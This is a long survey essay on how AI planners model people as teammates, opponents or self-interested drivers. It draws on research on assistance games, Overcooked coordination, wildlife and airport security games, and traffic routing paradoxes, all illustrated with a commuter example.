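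The remedy is risky because the person may not be trying to teach the robot anything. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, whenever the person and robot share payoffs, a robot that takes actions at face value with a person who is teaching does better than a robot that looks for lessons with a person who isn't. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that looking for lessons still makes the robot more responsive to the person. This responsiveness may be worth the risk when someone is building with a robot and watching what it does. But when Jane drives to work, she is just trying to get there, so an assistant that treated her drive as a lesson would probably be wrong.

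### Self-play and the Overcooked experiments

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, so it in effect assumes that humans play as it does. Self-play and related methods have produced agents that beat human experts at games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why this success may not carry over to teamwork. In the first, the machine plays against a human and picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points. The human blunders, and the machine gets 7. In the second, the two are teammates, and the machine picks the move that leads to 8 points if both play perfectly. The human blunders again, and the team gets 1 point, the lowest possible score.

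To test the idea, the researchers built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then plate and serve the soup for 20 points. The game had five kitchens, including a cramped one where the cooks keep colliding and one where neither can finish a soup alone. For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, split the data in two, and trained a model on each half to imitate human play. They trained a new agent with one model as its partner, then tested it in games of 400 time steps with the other model standing in for a human.

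Self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the human stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did considerably better with the stand-in. A poor human model could also do harm. A planner that relied on one imitation model while playing with the other often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing, partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from both models to keep the planning manageable.

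Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored the other agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play, and p < 0.01 against agents trained in a small population). The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, they kept going one way round and bumping into people until the people gave way.

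These results exclude 41 games that Carroll and colleagues discarded, some because they were broken and others because the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. When the uncooperative games were included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). The participants in those games had been given a shared goal but pursued a different one, so the assumption of a shared goal failed even in an experiment designed around it.

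Later Overcooked studies trained agents with more varied partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent trained for the official score added onions anyway and spoiled her soups, so the paper recommends training with partners who have different preferences, even ones that lower the score. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on many different ways of sharing the work. In the ring-shaped kitchen, with 25 participants, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner. *CooT* (2025) studied agents that learn to coordinate with a new partner during play. Its instructions also set the participants' goal, which was to serve as many orders as they could.

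### Assistance at a larger scale

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to a block earns both of them a point, and each wrong change loses them a point.

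An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, did almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network uses the history of the game to predict the blueprint and the person's next move, and a search like those in Go programs then looks for actions that work well across the likely blueprints. When a person removes one block from a wall that the assistant has built too high, the assistant infers the intended height and removes the other extra blocks.

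In simulation, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built only 3%. Sixteen real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

These results depended on a good model of the human. Two models that pursued the reward almost optimally, one of them close to Boltzmann rationality, completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. These models also predicted individual actions badly. Models that imitated human play predicted actions well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues got the most useful assistants by combining imitation with planning. Although the people in this study had a known, fixed goal, the goal alone didn't predict what they would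 do.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied assistance games to language-model assistants. Here θ is a description in words of what the user wants. The assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about θ, updates it after each message, and asks a question only if the expected improvement in the outcome exceeds a penalty for asking. Suppose the assistant assigns a 70% probability to Jane wanting the fastest route. A correct choice is worth 1 point, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question that would settle the matter carries a penalty of 0.1. Asking is worth 0.9 and guessing 0.7, so the assistant asks. If the probability were 95%, guessing would be worth 0.95, so it would guess.

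On simulated cooking tasks, the method satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would answer. The user's intent also stays the same throughout a conversation, which is reasonable for someone who wants an omelette but less so for a commuter, whose preferences can change over years of travel. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), which trains models to choose between guessing, asking and hedging, leaves inferring preferences over time to future work.

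### Keeping up with a partner who changes

A simple way to follow a changing person is to give recent observations more weight. For Jane, the assistant could keep an estimate p of how likely she is to drive and update it each day:

new p = (1 − α) × old p + α × (1 if she drove, 0 if she didn't)

After months of driving, p is close to 1. With α at 0.1, it falls below one half after seven bus rides, whereas a plain average over fifty drives would need more than fifty bus rides. But the assistant also reacts to noise. If Jane drives on a random 62% of days and nothing about her changes, the estimate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

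Another approach is to keep models of several types of person and work out which one currently fits. Carroll and colleagues suggested this for Overcooked, with the agent choosing the likeliest of several human models during play. The earlier example of the car-lover who might switch to preferring the bus on any day is similar, because the assistant can never rule out the bus-lover. The assistant adapts quickly when the new behaviour matches a type on its list, but if Jane starts cycling, an assistant that knows only car-lovers and bus-lovers will misread her.

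When a person's behaviour changes gradually, the planner can let their parameters drift over time. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *AToM* for a robot that repeatedly meets the same pedestrian. People often keep their distance from an unfamiliar robot and come closer once they trust it. In the model, the pedestrian and the robot each have a maximum speed and a preferred distance from others, collected in θ. The model assumes that θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + δₜ, where δₜ is a small random step. At each moment, the robot predicts the pedestrian's path by solving a game in which both try to reach their destinations efficiently without getting too close.

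The robot then compares the prediction with what the pedestrian does and corrects θ using an Unscented Kalman Filter. The filter predicts a path for each of several parameter values around its current estimate, then shifts the estimate towards the values that fit best. Larger assumed steps make the filter faster to adapt but more sensitive to noise, as a larger α does in the simple formula.

In a simulated doorway, the pedestrian went from cautious to cooperative to aggressive over 15 rounds. A robot using a standard model that didn't adapt collided with the pedestrian in seven rounds, while a robot using AToM's predictions waited when it needed to. The simulation favoured AToM somewhat, because in the other scenarios the researchers scripted the changes in speed and distance that the filter is designed to track. Ten real people then went through a doorway with the robot 20 times each, without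 any collisions. One always went first after the fifth round, while another went first for several rounds and later began giving way. The researchers didn't test a rival method in this part of the study, so it doesn't show how much the adaptation helped.

AToM shows that game models need not hold objectives fixed, since the pedestrian's preferred distance is part of her cost function and drifts. Liao and colleagues interpret the drift as a change in what she believes about the robot. It could equally be a change in how much closeness bothers her, since her path through the doorway would look the same. Her destination stays fixed and is known to the robot.

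### Can one fixed goal explain the change?

Defenders of fixed objectives can argue that preferences only seem to change, and *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models a case where this is true. A person and a robot repeatedly play the same game for a shared reward. The robot knows all the payoffs, while the person starts out wrong about some of them and gradually learns the true values. Her choices change as she learns, even though the reward stays the same.

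θ can also be richer. Laidlaw and colleagues let it hold any information that encodes the shared goal. Jane's θ might include arriving by nine, spending less than a certain amount each month, and being fit for a walking holiday in June. If she drives all winter and starts walking to the bus stop in April, an assistant that had considered such goals would take the switch as evidence of a plan she'd had all along.

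θ can also be a complete schedule of tastes, such as "prefers the car for ten weeks and the bus after that". The assistant doesn't know Jane's schedule, but the schedule never changes. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a flip each day is one way to assign probabilities to the possible schedules. An assistant that assumes a fixed, unknown schedule can therefore make exactly the same predictions as one that assumes tastes change at random. I think the defenders are right about prediction, and nobody could use a travel log to prove them wrong.

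This would require Jane to know on her first day that she'd come to like the bus in week eleven, because the human in an assistance game sees θ at the start. The schedule is also settled before the game begins, so the game can't represent an assistant that changes her reward. In practice, a long list of possible goals helps only if it includes the right one and the assistant hasn't nearly ruled that goal out, as the robot with the blocks had.

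### The commuter and the fuel-saving assistant

Even a perfect model of Jane's goals wouldn't make her a teammate in saving fuel. In an assistance game, the machine has the same payoff as the person it helps, so fuel counts only as much as Jane cares about it. If she values the drive at −35 and the bus at −38, knows both travel times, and doesn't care about fuel, the assistant should advise her to drive. That advice helps Jane but does nothing to reduce the city's fuel use, which is presumably a goal of the US Department of Energy's research agency, a partial funder of the work by Mohan and colleagues.

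If the designers instead give the assistant the city's goal and assume that Jane shares that goal, the assistant will expect her to take the bus because it saves fuel. The assistant is then in the same position as the Overcooked agent that kept putting onions in the tomato soup. Feedback might teach it that Jane usually ignores its advice, but the model would not explain why very well.

*Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* (Azaria, 2022) argues that real interactions are almost never fully cooperative or fully opposed. A navigation app, for instance, may send drivers through particular places to collect information. One of the paper's proposals is for the machine to maximise a weighted sum, β × its own utility + (1 − β) × the person's. If a bus trip adds 5 points to the city's utility and takes 3 from Jane's, the assistant should prefer the bus when 5β > 3(1 − β), that is, when β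 is above 0.375.

The weight sets the assistant's objective, but Jane still chooses by her own score, which is higher for the car. The assistant has to find an incentive worth 3 points to her, such as a cheaper fare, and predict whether she'll accept it. Azaria also warns that people adapt to a machine's policy. If the assistant offers discounts only to regular drivers, some bus passengers will have a reason to start driving.

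The teammate model does fit part of the trip. Once Jane has decided to take the bus, she and the assistant share the goal of getting her to it on time. The assistant can detect that she is running late, tell her that the stop has moved, or ask whether she has a meeting at nine. At this stage, it doesn't matter that only one of them aims to save fuel.

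## People as opponents with known payoffs

Some people really do want a planner to fail. A poacher wants to set snares where the rangers won't look, and a smuggler wants to use the terminal without the sniffer dog. Game theory offers planners a rule for such cases that needs no human model. For each plan x, the planner works out the worst utility u that any response a could produce, then picks the plan whose worst result is best:

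max over x of [ min over a of u(x, a) ]

This is minimax reasoning, usually called maximin when the scores are gains instead of losses. *Game Theory and Security* (Tambe, 2022) gives an example with two airport terminals and one patrol. In each cell, the first number is the defender's utility and the second is the attacker's.

| | Attack on terminal 1 | Attack on terminal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol at terminal 1 | 4, −3 | −1, 1 |
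| Patrol at terminal 2 | −5, 5 | 2, −1 |

If the patrol always guards terminal 1, the worst result for the defender is −1. She can do better with a random schedule. If the patrol is at terminal 1 with probability p, an attack there gives her 4p − 5(1 − p) = 9p − 5 on average, and an attack on terminal 2 gives her 2 − 3p. Both equal 0.25 when p is 7/12, or about 58%. She then averages 0.25 however the attacker chooses his target, so she doesn't need to know his objective, even if it changes every day. She only needs to know her own payoffs and that the attacker can't see where the patrol is that morning.

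In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a perfect opponent can hold the defender to exactly this amount, so she loses nothing by being cautious against him. But the terminal game isn't zero-sum, and a defender who knows what the attacker wants may be able to do better than 0.25.

### Committing to a patrol plan

A Stackelberg security game adds that knowledge. The defender commits to a random patrol plan, and the attacker studies it and then chooses a target. If the plan covers target i with probability xᵢ, the expected utilities of an attack there are:

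defender: Uᵈ(i) = xᵢRᵈᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Pᵈᵢ

attacker: Uᵃ(i) = xᵢPᵃᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵃᵢ

R is a reward and P is a penalty. The defender earns her reward if she has covered the target, and the attacker earns his if she hasn't. The basic game assumes that both players know all four numbers for every target.

At the airport, the attacker expects 5 − 8p from terminal 1 and 2p − 1 from terminal 2. He prefers terminal 1 until p reaches 60%, and the defender's result from an attack there improves as p rises. Her best plan is therefore to set p at 60%, which gives her 0.40 if he attacks terminal 1. But at exactly 60% he is indifferent, and if he attacks terminal 2 she gets only 0.20. The standard solution assumes that he breaks ties in her favour, because she could make him prefer terminal 1 by lowering p very slightly. Compared with maximin, relying on his payoffs gains her 0.15 if he attacks terminal 1 and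 loses her 0.05 if he attacks terminal 2.

Tambe's group put this into practice at Los Angeles airport in 2007 with ARMOR, a program that scheduled patrols with dogs. Later programs scheduled air marshals on flights and US Coast Guard patrols around ports and ferries.

### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR models the attacker as perfectly rational. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games*, considered this a reasonable model of a highly intelligent enemy, but warned that the resulting plan could do badly against people who decide differently. They asked 40 people to play the attacker in 35 versions of an airport game, choosing one of eight gates for real money. One of their planners used quantal response, which applies the logit rule to the attacker's expected utility. It uses λ in place of μ, so a larger λ means fewer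 mistakes. They reported that their new methods outperformed the leading model of human behavior at the time.

In the terminal game, an attacker with λ = 1 is equally likely to choose either terminal when p is 60%, so the defender earns 0.30 on average instead of 0.40. She does best against him by raising p to about 64%, which earns her 0.35. The extra coverage makes him more likely to attack terminal 2, where she has less to lose.

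Quantal response still assumes that attackers multiply rewards and penalties by their probabilities. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that people use something simpler and replaced the attacker's expected utility with a weighted sum:

SU(i) = w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵃᵢ + w₃Pᵃᵢ

They called the result SUQR, for subjective utility quantal response. From the choices of 33 people in ten games, they estimated weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Ten percentage points of extra coverage therefore deter an attacker as much as a 2.7-point drop in reward. When p is 60%, SUQR with these weights predicts that 69% of attackers would choose terminal 2, mainly because it has less protection, while quantal response predicts an even split.

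The researchers then compared both models with people's choices in 100 other games. SUQR's predictions passed a statistical test of fit in 51% of the games, compared with 8% for quantal response. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to SUQR's sum didn't help.

### Is it worth modelling the attacker at all?

An alternative approach, robust optimisation, looks for a plan that still works well if the attacker behaves unexpectedly. An algorithm called MATCH does this by ensuring that if the attacker departs from his best choice, the defender loses at most β times as much as the attacker does. With β = 1, the MATCH plan for the airport sets p at about 59%. The defender gets 0.32 if the attacker makes his best choice, terminal 1, and 0.23 if he doesn't.

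In a 2012 comparison covering more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH beat the planner based on quantal response, even though the researchers had tuned λ carefully and hadn't tuned β at all. This made human models look like wasted effort. Nguyen and colleagues reopened the question with SUQR, using 547 people and 11,102 games. They counted how often each planner did better by a statistically significant margin over 22 sets of payoffs:

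| Attackers | SUQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They made fewer mistakes than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but they were far from perfect. In all 22 cases, the SUQR planner did better against them than a planner that assumed perfect rationality, and the difference was significant in 19.

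I think these results show that a good human model is worth having, but they don't settle the dispute as firmly as the first row suggests. The researchers picked payoffs for which the competing algorithms produced clearly different plans, so the margins may be smaller in ordinary games. They also built an improved MATCH that used SUQR's weighted sum and a β chosen with SUQR's help. The SUQR planner beat that version only five times and lost to it three times. Much of the SUQR planner's advantage over the original MATCH therefore came from a better description of what attackers care about, which a cautious planner can also use.

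### The poaching game

All these experiments treated each attack as a separate event, but a poacher returns to the same park month after month and remembers what happened. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) studied this with an online game in which people played poachers trying to snare a hippopotamus. The park was a grid of 25 cells, and nine rangers guarded one cell each. Players saw the reward, the penalty and the probability of meeting a ranger in every cell, but not where the rangers were that day. The reward was the number of animals in the cell, reduced for distance.

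The researchers tested several planners on up to four arrangements of the same 96 animals, with new players for each combination of planner and arrangement. Each group played five rounds over an average of 2.3 weeks, and about 38 people per group completed all five. Keeping players in the study took repeated reminders and a bonus for finishing. In the first round, every planner used the maximin plan because it had no data. After each round, the planners that learned from data refitted their models to the attacks so far and changed the patrols.

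Plain SUQR failed at once. It gave coverage a positive weight, as though poachers liked rangers, because players avoided the most heavily guarded cells but often chose moderately guarded ones. Kar and colleagues proved that with a positive weight the planner's best plan is to put the same rangers in the same cells every day, which leaves the other cells permanently open. They solved this by passing coverage through a curve before weighting it:

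f(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

The fitted curve was S-shaped. Players treated low and medium risks of capture as smaller than they were, and high risks as larger. This is the opposite of the pattern in prospect theory, a well-known account of risky choice.

Players also responded to their own results. After a successful attack, 75.2% chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52.45% after a failure. Targets counted as similar if they had similar coverage, animal numbers, penalties and distances, so a similar target could be in a different part of the park.

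### How SHARP uses past results

Kar and colleagues built a model called SHARP around this pattern. For each type of target, it computes a vulnerability score for every round:

V = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

The average of V over all rounds so far is the target's attractiveness, A, which runs from −1 to 1. SHARP then adjusts the weights in the attacker's utility:

(1 − dA)ω₁f(x) + (1 + dA)ω₂φ + (1 + dA)ω₃P + (1 − dA)ω₄D

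Here φ is the number of animals, P the penalty and D the distance. After a run of successes, animals count for more, and rangers and distance deter the poacher less. The fitted ω₃ was negative, which counterintuitively makes a larger penalty attractive, so the penalty term also rises. The factor d controls how much weight SHARP gives to past results. In a five-round game, d is 1/4 after the first round, 1/3 after the second and higher after later rounds.

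With one set of weights from the study, a cell with 25% coverage, two animals, a penalty of −1 and a distance of 4 has a utility of about −0.31 before any adjustment. If every attack on such cells succeeded in round one, A is 1 and the utility rises to about 0.82, which roughly triples the odds of an attack there relative to a cell whose utility hasn't changed. For a type of target that no player has seen yet, SHARP estimates V from the five most similar types that players have seen.

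In round two, every learned model except SHARP did significantly worse than the maximin plan. On the arrangement with most animals near the park's edges, the version of SUQR with the curve scored −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin and −0.1 for SHARP.

Kar and colleagues blame the kind of data available rather than the amount. Only patrol coverage changed between rounds, and after one round the players had responded to only a few levels of it. A planner fitted to those responses has to extrapolate to patrols the players have never faced. When it searches for the plan with the best predicted score, it can easily choose one for which its predictions are badly wrong. With the animals concentrated in the centre, SUQR scored higher than maximin in each round from the third onwards, but it took until round five to make up its earlier losses. The other two learned models never made up theirs.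 One of them was the basis of PAWS, a program designed for real wildlife patrols, and it did worst of all over the five rounds.

SHARP beat the other models throughout, although its advantage over maximin in that second round was only 0.08. Its success is more convincing because the researchers tested it on new players and two new arrangements of animals, rather than only on the earlier groups whose behaviour had informed its design. A version that gave the record full weight from the start did worse, so some of SHARP's success came from giving the record less weight when there was little data.

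### Adaptation without a change of preferences

The poachers changed their behaviour from round to round even though their payoffs were fixed. The animals, distances and penalties were the same in all five rounds, and players still earned a bonus that depended on the cell they attacked. The experiment is therefore evidence that people adapt, but not that they came to want something different. It also isn't clear that they learned anything useful, because the map already gave them the probability of meeting a ranger. A player who got away with attacking a cell with 30% coverage had mostly been lucky. He may have distrusted the map or just repeated what had worked.

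Some of the gap between 75.2% and 52.45% may not come from players reacting to their results. A player who always picks lightly guarded cells will succeed often and choose similar cells again, while one who picks at random will fail more often and rarely repeat a choice. The fairest comparison would be between players who attacked the same cell in the same round, some of whom met a ranger by chance. The longer journal version, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), added experiments on how much past success and failure affect later attacks.

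SHARP also complicates the claim by Mohan and colleagues that game models give opponents fixed objective functions. The utility it assigns to the same cell can rise from −0.31 to 0.82 between rounds, so a security game with a changing utility function existed four years before their paper. But the change depends entirely on where attacks have succeeded, and the animals are worth the same to the poacher throughout, so it is easier to understand as a change in his expectations than in his preferences.

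### Tests in real parks

The journal version also tested SHARP at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia, with wildlife security experts as the players, and reported that it outperformed competing models. These experts probably know far more about poaching than the average online worker, but unlike poachers, they didn't risk losing their own snares.

Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, studied real poachers through patrol records from two Ugandan parks between 2010 and 2016. They divided the parks into squares of one kilometre and modelled the probability of finding illegal activity in each with a logistic curve applied to:

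aᵢ + β × current patrol effort + γ × past patrol effort

The term aᵢ is the square's lasting attractiveness to poachers. The model must include current effort because rangers who search harder find more snares. The estimate of γ was negative in every version, which means past patrols deterred poaching. In Murchison Falls National Park, increasing a year's patrolling by one standard deviation cut the odds of finding poaching the next year by about a quarter. Poaching also became more likely in a square after rangers found more of it in neighbouring squares, which suggests that some poachers moved.

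Past discoveries of snares predicted a larger drop than past patrols did. Xu and colleagues argue that poachers notice a missing snare more readily than a passing patrol. Part of that drop could be chance, because a square with an unusually high count one year tends to have a lower count the next, even without deterrence. The deterrence finding itself is more convincing. As with the BART forecast, a model with fixed preferences explained a change in behaviour by including a change in circumstances.

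These poachers had much less information than the attacker in a Stackelberg game. Of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth National Park, only 111 were direct encounters with poachers, so few poachers could have studied the rangers' plan closely. Tambe describes them as "not fully strategic", and his group's wildlife work relies heavily on using past data to predict where snares will be. In Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary, rangers using PAWS found 521 snares a month in 2019, compared with 101 a month in 2018. The increase is encouraging, but it could be due to more patrolling or more snares rather than better predictions.

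### Combining a human model with caution

Recent work combines the two sides of the MATCH dispute. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to predict how many snares poachers will set in each part of a park. Its squared error on real poaching data was 23.46, about 4% lower than the 24.40 of a linear regression. The planner doesn't fully trust even this model. It chooses a random patrol plan π by solving:

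max over π of [ min over τ of E[u] ], subject to KL(τ ‖ p) ≤ ρ

Here p is the model's predicted distribution of snares, τ is a distribution the rangers might actually face, and KL measures how far τ is from p. When ρ is zero, the planner takes the prediction as correct. As ρ grows, the planner prepares for larger errors, and the plan moves towards minimax over everything the model considers possible. The planner is playing against an imaginary opponent that makes the prediction wrong in the most harmful way.

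*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses a human model to make a defender's plan more robust. The defender places decoys in a computer network to trap hackers. A planner that assumed a quantal attacker earned 46% to 175% more than one that assumed a perfect attacker, including when its λ was wrong. The two planners' decoy plans were often almost identical, although the researchers had expected the quantal planner to win by spreading decoys more widely. The main weakness of the perfect-attacker plan was that, like the standard solution, it relied on the attacker to choose whichever of several equally good options suited the defender. Such ties are common in real networks, which contain many interchangeable machines.

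The airport example has the same weakness. The plan with p at 60% should earn the defender 0.40, but she gets 0.30 if the attacker breaks the tie with a coin toss. Rahman and colleagues also found that a moderately error-prone attacker does more damage than a perfect one, and the same is true at the airport. The defender can earn 1.5 against an attacker who picks terminals at random, by always guarding terminal 1. She can earn 0.40 against the perfect attacker of the standard solution, but at most about 0.30 against one with λ around 5. Real people may differ from both kinds of attacker, and the hackers in Rahman and colleagues' study were all simulated.

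### Why worst-case planning misfits a commuter

In a security game, as Yang and colleagues define it, protecting a target makes an attack on it worse for the attacker and better for the defender. A faster bus, by contrast, is good for both Jane and her travel assistant.

A planner that assumes the worst response from someone who isn't an adversary can become useless. Suppose a bus recommendation gains the city 5 points if Jane accepts it and loses 0.1 through annoyance if she doesn't. In the worst case she ignores it, so a maximin planner sends nothing and scores zero. But the message is worth sending if the chance that she accepts is above 2%. Maximin makes sense at the airport because the attacker is looking for the defender's weak point. Jane isn't trying to exploit the assistant, so the planner should weight her least helpful response only by its probability.

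Security planners also gain from being unpredictable, because rangers who patrol at random are hard to avoid. But Jane should know exactly what the assistant will do, just as passengers need to know when a bus will run.

The assistant also doesn't know Jane's payoffs. A park can estimate a poacher's reward by counting animals, but the assistant has to estimate how much Jane values half an hour with a book from her choices or from what she says. It can reasonably allow for errors in that estimate, as the snare planner does with its forecast, without assuming that Jane is its opponent.

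Some passengers fit the opponent model. An and Tambe describe trials of TRUSTS, a program to deter fare evasion on the Los Angeles Metro. A passenger who hopes to ride without paying wants to know where the inspectors will be, so the operator has good reason to make their locations hard to predict. But when the same passenger is choosing between the train and driving, the operator should make the train's movements as predictable as possible.

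## Drivers as players in a routing game

Jane's drive takes 35 minutes partly because of other drivers. If enough of them moved onto her route, another route would become faster for her, and by taking it she would slow somebody else down. Transport planners describe this situation as a routing game, in which each driver wants to minimise her own travel cost. The other drivers are neither Jane's teammates nor her opponents, because none of them is trying to help her or gains from her delay. In the basic version of the game, the cost is travel time, and every driver has the same objective every day.

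The usual prediction in a routing game is a user equilibrium, a traffic pattern in which no driver can save time by switching routes while everyone else keeps theirs. The transport analyst John Wardrop wrote in 1952 that "the journey times in all routes actually used are equal", and that any unused route would take longer (quoted in Zhu and Levinson's 2015 paper *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*). This is expected because drivers would switch to a faster route until it was no longer faster. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) counts routing games among the most successful applications of game theory.

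### Two roads and a toll

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Drivers choose between a long road, which always takes an hour, and a short road, which takes x hours when a share x of them use it. The short road never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it, and everyone's trip takes an hour.

If half the drivers took the long road instead, their trips would still take an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 0.75 hours. For any share x on the short road, the average is:

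(1 − x) × 1 + x × x

This is smallest when x is 0.5. But drivers won't split up this way on their own, because anyone on the long road could halve her travel time by switching.

Charging drivers on the short road a toll worth half an hour of their time solves the problem. If Jane's time is worth $12 an hour, that is $6. Travel time plus toll on the short road is now equivalent to x + 0.5 hours, which equals the long road's 1 hour when x is 0.5. The toll also equals the delay that each driver on the short road causes the others at the best split. Economists call this marginal cost pricing, and *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) studies it as a way to influence selfish drivers. Drivers on the short road spend half an hour travelling and pay the equivalent of another half-hour, so they are no better off than before the toll unless the city spends the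 money on something they value.

Suppose that 60% of drivers stay on the short road out of habit, whatever it costs. The short road then costs each driver the equivalent of 1.1 hours, so the other 40% all take the long road. The average trip takes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76 hours, only slightly more than the best possible 0.75. Habit adds little time here because the average changes slowly near its minimum. If 90% of drivers stayed on the short road out of habit, the average would be 0.91 hours.

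A planner that doesn't account for the habit could still set the wrong toll. If it predicted 50% of drivers on the short road and observes 60%, it may conclude that the toll is too low. Doubling the toll would make the habitual drivers pay twice as much without changing anyone's route. Studies of real congestion charges could show how long such habits last.

The ratio between the average travel time in the worst equilibrium and the best possible average is called the price of anarchy. In Pigou's example it is 1 / 0.75, or 4/3. Mathematicians have proved that it can't exceed 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic. When the relationship isn't linear, the ratio can be much larger.

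### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road can slow everyone down. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2012) illustrates this with 18 commuters and two routes. Each route has one stretch with a fixed cost of 210 and another that costs each driver 10 times the number of drivers on it. This congested stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. In equilibrium nine commuters take each route, and each commuter's cost is 90 + 210 = 300.

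Now the city builds a zero-cost link from the middle of the northern route to the middle of the southern one. A driver can use both congested stretches and avoid both slow ones. The first driver to do this has a cost of only 90 + 100 = 190, so others follow. When all 18 do it, each has a cost of 180 + 180 = 360, a fifth more than before the link was built. Going back to an old route would raise a driver's cost to 390.

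The lecture *System Optimum, Price of Anarchy, and Congestion Pricing* includes another Braess network, where total travel time is 552 in equilibrium, about 11% higher than the 498 with the best routing.

### Pricing autonomous cars around human drivers

AI planners can use the routing game to predict how drivers will respond to their decisions. In *The Green Choice* (2019), Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues designed a planner for a ride-hailing service with autonomous cars. The service shares several parallel roads with human drivers, and its planner sets a price for a ride on each road. Some riders accept a slower road because it is cheaper, which leaves more room on the faster ones. The human drivers then take whichever road is quickest.

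The planner uses a different human model for each group. It assumes that the human drivers care only about time and reach a user equilibrium. For the riders it uses the logit rule, with weights on travel time, price and the option to walk. It learns each rider's weights from her choices between imaginary trips, and it selects the comparisons that should be most informative. It then searches for prices that keep average travel time low and the number of people served high, while earning a minimum profit.

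In a simulated network of four roads, selfish routing could settle into several equilibria. The average trip took 400 seconds in one of them and 126 seconds in the best. With the planner's prices, the average trip took 111 seconds, and the service still carried almost everyone who wanted a ride.

The researchers then asked 21 people 40 questions each and used the answers to set prices on five other networks. The same people chose between the priced routes and walking. On all five networks, the average travel time was lower than in the best selfish equilibrium with the same amount of traffic, and on two it was about half. But on the network with the shortest roads, most people preferred to walk. Traffic there was 1.04 cars a second instead of the predicted 1.66, and profit was about a third of the forecast.

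The participants acted only as riders, and they chose from a menu without taking the trip. The human drivers were simulated and always reached the best equilibrium available to them. The study therefore tests the logit model of the riders, but not the assumption that real drivers reach an equilibrium.

### Route choice in the laboratory

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, tested that assumption directly. In each of 12 sessions, 18 people, mostly students, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The travel times depended on how many people chose each road:

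main road: 6 + 2 × (number of drivers)

side road: 12 + 3 × (number of drivers)

In each round, players earned 40 points minus their travel time. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road, so the travel time on both roads is 30 and everyone earns 10 points.

The average number of drivers on the side road was 5.98 in the six sessions where players learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 in the six where they learned the times on both roads. Both averages were very close to the prediction. But the number kept fluctuating, and even late in the sessions it was typically between one and two drivers away from the average. When eight people chose the side road, the travel time was 36 there and 26 on the main road.

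Between four and five of the 18 players changed roads in a typical round. Players who switched more often tended to earn less. The game has another equilibrium, in which everyone picks a road at random with the same fixed odds, but it predicts 72% more switching than Selten and colleagues observed.

Players also responded to the same experience in opposite ways. About 44% usually left a road after a bad result, which makes sense if a road that is crowded today will also be crowded tomorrow. Another 14% usually left after a good result, apparently because they expected others to crowd onto it. The remaining 42% showed no strong tendency. As in the poaching game, people kept changing their choices although the payoffs stayed the same.

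Braess's paradox also occurs when real people choose the routes. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) had groups play 40 rounds on the 18-driver network without the free link and 40 rounds with it. Some groups played with the link first, but the order made no difference. With the link in place, players slowly converged on the route that uses it, even though their earnings fell sharply.

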